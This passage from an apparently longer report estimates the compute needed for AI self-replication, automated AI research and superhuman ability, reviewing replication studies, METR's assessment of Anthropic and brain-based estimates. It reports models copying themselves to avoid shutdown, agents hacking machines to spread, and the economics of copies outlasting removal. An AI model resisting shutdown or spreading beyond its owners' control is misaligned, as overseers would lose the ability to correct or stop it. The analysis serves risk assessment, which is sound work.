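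The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models. The researchers supplied the login credentials, the weights, the start-up scripts and a separate virtual machine with one 80-gigabyte chip as the target. The system had to work out the steps, transfer the files, find and install some missing software, and start the copy. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

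Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, and one of that size, Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded three times. The best rate was seven in ten, achieved by a model with 32 billion parameters and another almost four times its size. This is good evidence that fairly small models can complete a long installation job. The trials provide little evidence about survival, because the target machine was free, the login service was a simplified one on a local network, and nobody was trying to stop the copy.

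The Fudan papers also report that AI systems avoided shutdown by copying themselves. In 2024, the researchers had added code that responded to a shutdown signal by ordering the system to replicate, so the model was following an instruction. In 2025, they reported that in some runs a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that humans meant to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions. The 2025 result is evidence about what a model might be inclined to do, while most of the other tests measure what it can do when told.

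*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) also separates ability from inclination. It gave more than 20 agents realistic jobs, such as keeping a service running under threat of termination, and found that risky replication was common. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test in which an automated process keeps scaling down the agent's services to reclaim resources. This test is closer to real opposition, but a process that frees up machines on a schedule is a much weaker obstacle than an investigator looking for the agent.

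An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rates the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Much of the disagreement arises because the Fudan researchers supplied the credentials and a free machine, while RepliBench tested whether a model could get such things for itself. The review finds that neither study shows sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

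### Harder tests in 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, did not give agents a login, so they had to break into each machine before copying a model onto it. Open-weight models completed the whole sequence, and the leading commercial models did so more often. According to The Decoder, the success rate of frontier models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country and taking about 50 minutes per hop.

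Palisade measured the 81% success rate on machines it had made vulnerable on purpose, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that rate while copying an open-weight Qwen model rather than itself, so the copies were less capable than Opus. Qwen3.6-27B, which did copy itself, succeeded in about a third of attempts.

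In Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across much cheaper hardware, namely household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A nine-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters completed many individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, and stronger models replicated from end to end in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

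Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had simplified the experiments by removing some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the model controlling the experiments ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication. That is a fair objection to calling the result a demonstration, but a weaker one to the forecast, which is about models that don't exist yet.

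Outside the laboratory, AI agents have hacked into other people's systems and broken out of their test environments. Sourbut (2026) still classifies full escape as hypothetical in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*.

Short time horizons are no longer a reason to think that public AI models can't replicate without human help. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered any horizon below 20 hours too short for rogue replication, partly because agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours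 for public models, on a new set of tasks. This doesn't show that those models can replicate, because METR had not said that 20 hours would be enough.

### The floor under each definition

The estimates below are for training a model from scratch.

| What the system must do | Smallest suitable demonstration | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Copy itself, on request, to a prepared machine | Qwen2.5-14B | At most about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
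| Break into deliberately vulnerable machines and start copies there | Qwen3.6-27B | At most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Support itself and survive attempts to remove it | None | No known upper bound; perhaps 10^26 FLOP |

The first two figures use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, and if the 14-billion-parameter version had the same data, then

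6 × (1.48 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

or around 90 days on 420 H100s. For Qwen3.6-27B, the table assumes twice as many tokens, which is a guess. Both figures could be well above the true minimum, because a developer who cared only about replication could leave out most of what these general-purpose models learned.

The figure for survival is a rough forecast. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and nobody has shown that any of them can survive independently against opposition. That suggests a minimum near or above 10^26 FLOP, about sixty times the figure for copying on request. But the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence, because a fair test would mean releasing a replicator on the internet and then trying to get rid of it, which no responsible laboratory would do. A model that could survive might already exist, and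 the first proof would probably come from an accident or a crime.

Survival also differs from most capabilities because the required level can change. Installing a model on a prepared server will be the same task in five years, but staying on other people's servers depends on how hard the owners look. Better defences could therefore raise the minimum cost of a model that can survive, even as training gets cheaper. If a human accomplice supplies the money and the accounts, that minimum falls, perhaps close to the figure for breaking into weak machines.

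### What a replicator costs to run

A replicator has to pay for its computer or steal one. Take a model that fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, as Qwen3.6-27B does, and suppose that:

- the chip rents for $2 an hour, or $1,460 a month;
- a working copy earns $3 an hour around the clock, or $2,190 a month;
- starting a new copy costs one month's rent, because it earns nothing while it sets itself up.

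A working copy then has $730 a month to spare and needs two months to pay for another. In general,

new copies per copy = working months × (monthly earnings − monthly rent) ÷ start-up cost.

The population grows only if this number is above one. Here, that means copies must work for more than two months on average before someone shuts them down. If they earn $2.20 an hour instead of $3, they must last more than ten months. Defenders can therefore shrink the population without finding every copy, as long as they find copies faster than the survivors can pay for new ones.

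The assumed earnings may well be too high. Anyone can download the same open-weight model and rent the same chip, so customers have little reason to pay a replicator much more than $2 an hour for honest work. Fraud and theft might pay better, but they would also draw the attention of the people most likely to shut the copies down.

A more capable model could earn more, but it would also cost much more to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about eighteen H100s just to hold its parameters. Three servers with eight chips each would cost about $35,000 a month at the same price per chip, 24 times as much as the single chip, although they could handle many jobs at once.

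A replicator that breaks into other people's machines doesn't have to pay rent, so its growth depends on how many machines it can get into and how soon their owners notice. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. At five days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in 50 days if nobody removed any. Copies on a television box might last longer than copies on a rented server, because few people check what their television box is running, while someone reads the server's bill.

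All this adds very little to the compute floor. A single H100 running for a year at 50% utilisation performs 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of the estimate for training Qwen2.5-14B. But the running cost raises the ability a replicator needs, because a model that can copy itself must also earn or steal $1,460 a month to keep running.

### Whether replication is dangerous by itself

Barnett accepts that many replicators might be little more than a nuisance. UK AISI describes outcomes ranging from a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. Sourbut notes that cybercrime already does trillions of dollars of damage a year and that societies largely manage it. Experts consulted by Live Science worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques. A thousand copies of a model that can't design a pathogen may be no better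 at it than one copy, and they would compete for the same odd jobs.

Kinniment and colleagues see replication as dangerous because it undermines estimates of what a model can do. Evaluators normally judge a model by its performance in a test lasting hours or days. Once it can replicate outside human control, they have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time. Blackmail and ransomware are fairly simple crimes, but they could do serious damage at that scale. The copies might also fine-tune themselves for more dangerous work or train better successors.

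A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but no one could recall copies that carry their own weights. Pan and colleagues tested open-weight models for this reason, because a copy that relied on OpenAI's servers would stop when OpenAI stopped serving it. As Euronews explains, shutting down one infected computer does not help if working copies are running elsewhere, and stopping copies in several countries would require several governments to cooperate. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down global internet infrastructure. Even those might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

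Barnett's warning about shutdown concerns replicators that are already catastrophically dangerous, so it is compatible with his view that weaker ones might do little harm. It is still disputed whether a replicator that starts out harmless would stay harmless. Palisade points out that a capable system might replace its model with another one. If so, a weak replicator could become dangerous whenever somebody publishes better weights, without having to invent anything itself. Rent would slow the switch to larger models. Replicators that each run on a single rented chip would have to pay 24 times the rent per copy to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a better model that fit on the same chip would cost nothing extra to run.

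## Automation of AI research

A system that automates AI research could produce better models itself, whereas a weak replicator can become more dangerous only after someone publishes better weights. Besides paying to train such a system, its owner has to run many copies of it and enough experiments for them to learn from. Few groups own enough chips to do this.

### What counts as automation

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on a July 2025 workshop at the Georgetown University think tank, applies the term "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research. This definition is too broad for estimating a minimum cost, because it may already cover a code editor that completes a programmer's lines. Narrower definitions require AI to speed up progress by a stated factor, to take over the coding, or to do all of the research and development.

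Anthropic's threshold is a speed-up in AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR (2025) used a higher factor in its survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", defining rapid acceleration as AI progress going more than three times as fast.

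The closest thing to a threshold for coding is the High level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model reaches this level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. People would still choose what to study, while the AI would build and debug the experiments.

OpenAI's Critical level for automating all of AI research requires either a superhuman research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's 2025 framework asked whether a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. Of these definitions, only Google's includes the cost of running the automated researcher. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of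 Anthropic, describes AI research done without human involvement by a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He thinks there is at least a 60% chance of this by the end of 2028.

A threshold set at full automation could miss most of the danger. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI will speed up research substantially before it can do all of it. Barnett, citing Chan and colleagues (2026) among others, similarly argues for restraining weaker systems that accelerate AI development, because they may help build dangerous successors. He doesn't specify how much acceleration would justify restraint.

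### Faster researchers and faster progress

If AI made every researcher ten times as productive, AI progress would be less than ten times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and models improve partly because companies train them on more chips.

Researchers' productivity is itself hard to measure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so research must have sped up by less. If coding takes 60% of a researcher's time and goes eight times as fast, for example, the whole job goes

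1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.1 times as fast.

Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The result assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025, which is doubtful when AI writes most of them. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposes a stricter measure called "serial labor acceleration". AI gives an acceleration of four if a company would be equally happy to swap it for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models gave that much acceleration.

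Cotra starts from a doubling of the pace of progress and works back to the labour it would require. She measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose effective compute normally doubles three times a year, twice from better methods and once from bigger training runs. Twice the pace would be six doublings a year. If bigger training runs still supply one, better methods must supply five instead of two, or 2.5 times as many. These numbers are illustrative, but they agree with Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

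Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, finding methods 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour (2.5²). Cotra's full range is four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she thinks a sustained doubling might now require a labour speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. This is only weak support for her figure, because METR has found that people answering such surveys have trouble judging their own speed-up.

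The square root is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If labour had a weight of one-third and experiments two-thirds, progressing 2.5 times as fast would take 2.5³, or almost 16, times the labour. A published speed-up of ten could therefore mean that a lab's models are improving twice as fast as before, or considerably less than that.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR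 took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

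When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look bigger than they were. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the figure for Anthropic alone the better guide. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

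METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold may therefore depend on whether the threshold requires AI to cause all of the doubling or only most of it.

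In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

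METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 2.1, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic was still far below a doubling, as some informed observers had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

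METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

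The redactions matter most for predicting what happens next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, but outsiders can't check that finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

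Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The share of research that AI performs is useful for measuring automation, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. AI could perform 90% of the steps in a project and barely shorten it if the remaining 10% took most of the time. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend on the last parts of the job being no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

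Figures on compute would help show how much of a lab's hardware goes into improving its models. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Good at coding, weaker at judgement

Tests of individual abilities help explain why AI can double a lab's pace without replacing its researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

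METR's time horizons cover longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method METR used before the November update. METR paid skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, had AI agents attempt each task six times, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time a human needed. An agent's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

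A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a research project, people would still have to do the tasks that a model reliably fails. The human times also come from people who were new to the tasks, and someone already familiar with the project might finish much sooner.

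*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

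In one of the tests of judgement, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect both results if reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer. Someone designing an evaluation has to anticipate what other researchers will find useful, and may not learn for months whether they were right. Choosing a research direction, which determines how a lab uses its chips, is similar.

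### What it costs to train the model

Training a model that can double a leading company's pace of AI research probably takes around 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, and AI accounts for most of the company's recent acceleration. The figure could be several times too low if larger, unreleased models produced much of that acceleration. A model that can take over most of the coding would need no more compute than this, and perhaps less. Nobody has demonstrated a model that can do the whole research process, so the compute needed to train one has no known upper bound.

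However, a doubling of progress depends on the company as well as the model. Anthropic's staff choose the projects and supply the judgement that the models lack, and its data centres run the experiments. The same model would not double the pace of progress for someone with only a laptop's worth of compute. A speed-up is therefore a poor threshold for a law that applies to models, because whether a model meets it depends on who is using it.

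### How many researchers a stock of chips can run

A company that has just finished a large training run can use the same chips to run many copies of the new model. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that soon after full automation it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers.

A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could do the work of an AI researcher, and assume that:

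- its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes;
- it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP;
- each copy writes 50 tokens a second, day and night;
- each copy needs 10 gigabytes of chip memory for the text it is working on;
- the owner has H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which achieve 10% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second when generating text;
- half the chips run copies and the other half run experiments.

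Processing speed allows

(10^15 × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 10^11 × 50) = 10 copies per chip.

Memory allows fewer. Every group of chips that runs the model must hold one set of weights, which all the copies in the group share. A group of 64 chips has room for

(64 × 80 − 1,400) ÷ 10 = 372 copies,

or nearly six per chip. A group of 24 has room for only 52, or about two per chip, because the weights take up most of its memory.

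| Chips owned | AI researchers at once | Equivalent in 40-hour weeks | Experiment compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 52 | 220 people | 9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1,024 | 3,000 | 12,500 people | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 102,400 | 300,000 | 1.25 million people | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The third column assumes that a copy works at human speed but for 168 hours a week. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so this speed may be too low for work the model does well. The last column assumes that experiments achieve 50% of a chip's peak. The numbers of researchers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since nobody knows how large a model must be to do this job or how much text it must keep in memory.

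Counting these copies as "researchers" also overstates how much they would get done. Cotra points out that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person, and copies of one model may be worse than a human team because they tend to have the same ideas. The labour speed-up in her formula is closer to everybody thinking and working faster than to hiring more people. 300,000 copies would therefore make much less than 300,000 times the progress of one.

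Experiments would be a tighter limit. Suppose that a useful experiment occupies 64 chips for a day. An owner of 102,400 chips who used half of them for experiments could run 800 a day, or 292,000 a year, so each of the 300,000 AI researchers would get a turn about once a year. A sensible owner would run fewer researchers and more experiments. An owner of 48 chips who used 24 for experiments would need almost three days to do the same amount of computation as one experiment, and could finish about 137 a year.

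### A small group with a qualifying model

A small group that steals or downloads a model able to do AI research avoids the whole training cost, but it still has to pay for everything in the table. Sixteen H100s don't have enough memory to hold the weights in this example, let alone to run any copies of the model. The group could compress the model further or keep part of it in slower memory, but this would reduce its quality or speed. Covert projects might own many more chips, which would loosen the limit.

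Even with plenty of AI researchers, a lack of compute for experiments would slow the group down. In Cotra's formula, a group with as much research labour as a leading company but a hundredth of the experiment compute makes progress at a tenth of the pace. Real groups would have less of both. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do. This rough figure comes from a social media post, but even a gap a tenth as large would make Anthropic's speed-up a bad guide to what a thief could achieve with the same weights.

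The group would then have to train the improved model. Its 48 chips could perform about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 50% utilisation, so repeating a 10^26 FLOP training run would take more than 130 years. To finish in one year, the AI researchers would first have to find methods 130 times as efficient. The training would also use all the chips, leaving none for research while it ran. Fine-tuning the existing model is more realistic. At 1% of the original training compute, it would take the same chips about 16 months.

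The group would also lack Anthropic's engineers, training data and working code. These gaps matter as long as AI can't make the most important contributions alone. A model that could do the whole job could replace many of the missing experts and write much of the missing code, so the gaps would matter much less.

Barnett is more worried than this arithmetic suggests, because he argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A stolen or published model would then be dangerous on much smaller clusters than the one that trained it. He might be right if the best improvements come from reasoning, or from experiments small enough to run on a few chips. A model could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. If it learned the same amount from a sixteenth of the compute, Cotra's formula would give a fourfold increase in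 pace, though a leading company with the same model would get the same speedup.

A small group may not need fast general progress. Leading companies have to discover new methods, while a group far behind them can copy published ones and use its AI researchers to adapt them. A group that wants only a better biology model, for example, could devote its few experiments to that. With 52 AI researchers and 24 chips for experiments, it would have little hope of overtaking Anthropic, but it could still fine-tune a model for a purpose that Anthropic would refuse to support.

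## Broad superhuman ability

Automated researchers might eventually build a system that is better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has trained one yet, so there is no demonstrated upper bound on its cost. Forecasters have instead estimated the cost from the human brain, the only general intelligence known to work, or from trends in existing models.

### Human-level, superhuman and beyond organisations

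A human-level system matches a competent person at most cognitive work. A superintelligence, in the usual sense, exceeds the best human experts at everything or nearly everything. An even harder test is outperforming a whole organisation, such as a drug company whose thousands of employees specialise and check each other's work.

Unlike a human-level system, which only has to match people at most things, a broadly superhuman system must beat the best experts at everything. Its cost therefore depends on whichever skill is most expensive to train. For the models of late 2026, that skill is probably some form of judgement, which was their weak point in METR's tests. Improving it might take anywhere from slightly more training to vastly more.

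The owner of a human-level system can run many copies, so outperforming an organisation may depend more on inference than on training. If each copy needed one H100, 1,000 copies would need about $30 million of chips at 2025 prices. They might still do worse than 1,000 human specialists, because copies of one model tend to give similar answers.

Estimates based on the brain don't distinguish these levels well. A genius's brain is about the same size as anyone else's and uses about as much energy, so counting its operations gives roughly the same answer for an average office worker as for the mathematician John von Neumann. No brain has ever surpassed every expert at everything, so there is no brain on which to base an estimate for a superintelligence.

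### Counting the brain's operations

The most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. His main method counts the signals, or spikes, that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons:

- the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses;
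- each passes a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second on average;
- a computer needs perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each spike.

Multiplying the low ends gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ends gives 10^17. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and used the brain's energy consumption to calculate a physical limit on its computing. He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary.

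An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so one chip may already be as fast as a brain. To do a brain's work, it would also need enough memory, fast enough data transfer, and the right software. Carlsmith's figures assume all three, though he says the software may be very hard to create.

### From running a brain to training one

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used Carlsmith's work to estimate the training compute, and from that the cost, of a "transformative" model. Many copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but the model wouldn't have to be superhuman at everything.

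Her simplest calculation treats growing up as a training run. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to reach peak productivity, and the brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second over that time:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in four years, but Cotra did not think that would be enough, and she moved the median of this "lifetime anchor" up to 10^27. One reason was that AI systems learned from far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would have taken a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Another reason was that human technology tends to compare worse with nature in the energy needed to make something than in the energy needed to run it, and training an AI system is more like making something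 than running it.

A further adjustment took the median to about 10^28. The largest training run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP, and companies could have afforded much larger ones. She argued that if a little more compute were enough for a transformative model, somebody would probably have trained one already.

The "evolution anchor" is the other extreme. It includes all the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds that comes to

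10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

She gave about a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. That amount is generous because natural selection is a wasteful way to search. For example, populations grew as large as their habitats could support, whether or not a smaller population would have evolved the same improvements.

Cotra put most of her weight on a third approach, which assumes a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and asks how much data it would need:

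training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

"Seconds per example" is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second if a few words are enough, but it might be years for a skill like running a research project. Her medians were 10^31 FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium ones and 10^38 for long ones. According to Epoch AI, she gave the three horizons a combined weight of 65%, compared with 10% for the evolution anchor and 5% for the lifetime anchor.

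### A human-level system on a gaming PC

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a much lower estimate, but only for the hardware needed to run a system as good at science as von Neumann. He supposes that somebody has already discovered how to build the system and that researchers have had about three years to make it efficient. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card of the time, would be enough to run it at human speed.

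Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but thinks its upper end is too large. He estimates 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and allows one FLOP for each. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second, close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes thinks even this estimate is too high, because a computer could run the brain's learning method directly instead of imitating neurons. He compares this with running old video games on a PC. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, while rougher imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would cut the estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for this reason, but admits that he doesn't justify the number.

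Memory is the weaker part of his case. He guessed that a compressed GPT-3 takes up 100 gigabytes and holds a hundred times as much factual and linguistic knowledge as a person, which would put a person's knowledge at 1 gigabyte. He assumed this knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so he estimated 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes.

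In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. He raised his limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also acknowledged that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs to learn. These differ because a learner may have to keep track of many possible explanations, most of them wrong, until the evidence favours one.

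Byrnes kept his 75%, saying that he had already allowed for errors of this size. But the change matters for the machine he chose, because its RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for 10 gigabytes but not for 100. The rest would have to sit in the PC's slower main memory. That might be acceptable if, as he argues, most of what people know lies dormant at any moment, which is why they sometimes need a reminder to recall something. Two H100s, with 160 gigabytes between them, could hold all 100.

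The gaming PC covers only running the system, but Byrnes has a suggestion about training too. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. If the same ratio held for a machine running at 10^14 FLOP per second, training would take

10^14 × (20 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP,

or three months on sixteen H100s. For existing types of AI he cites a ratio of several hundred million instead of 20, which would raise the total to around 10^30 FLOP. Byrnes says that he has no great explanation for the difference.

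Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an even lower estimate. In an exchange quoted by Byrnes, he says a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He says humans might eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close could take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes doubts the 286 would be enough, because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is probably too slow even to process live video. He considers the disagreement unimportant for policy, since a human-level system that fits on a gaming PC would already be almost impossible to control by monitoring hardware.

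Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that a mind could need less computation than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a great many things in parallel, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. Some tasks take much less computation when done in sequence. Chess is evidence that a brain can be inefficient at a task. Paul Christiano, in a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, points out that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess at a superhuman level. Christiano thought it conceivable that something as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could outcompete people at it. Science seems to be a good deal harder than chess, since the leading models of 2026 are far larger than any chess program and still lack judgement.

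### Sparse brains and dense chips

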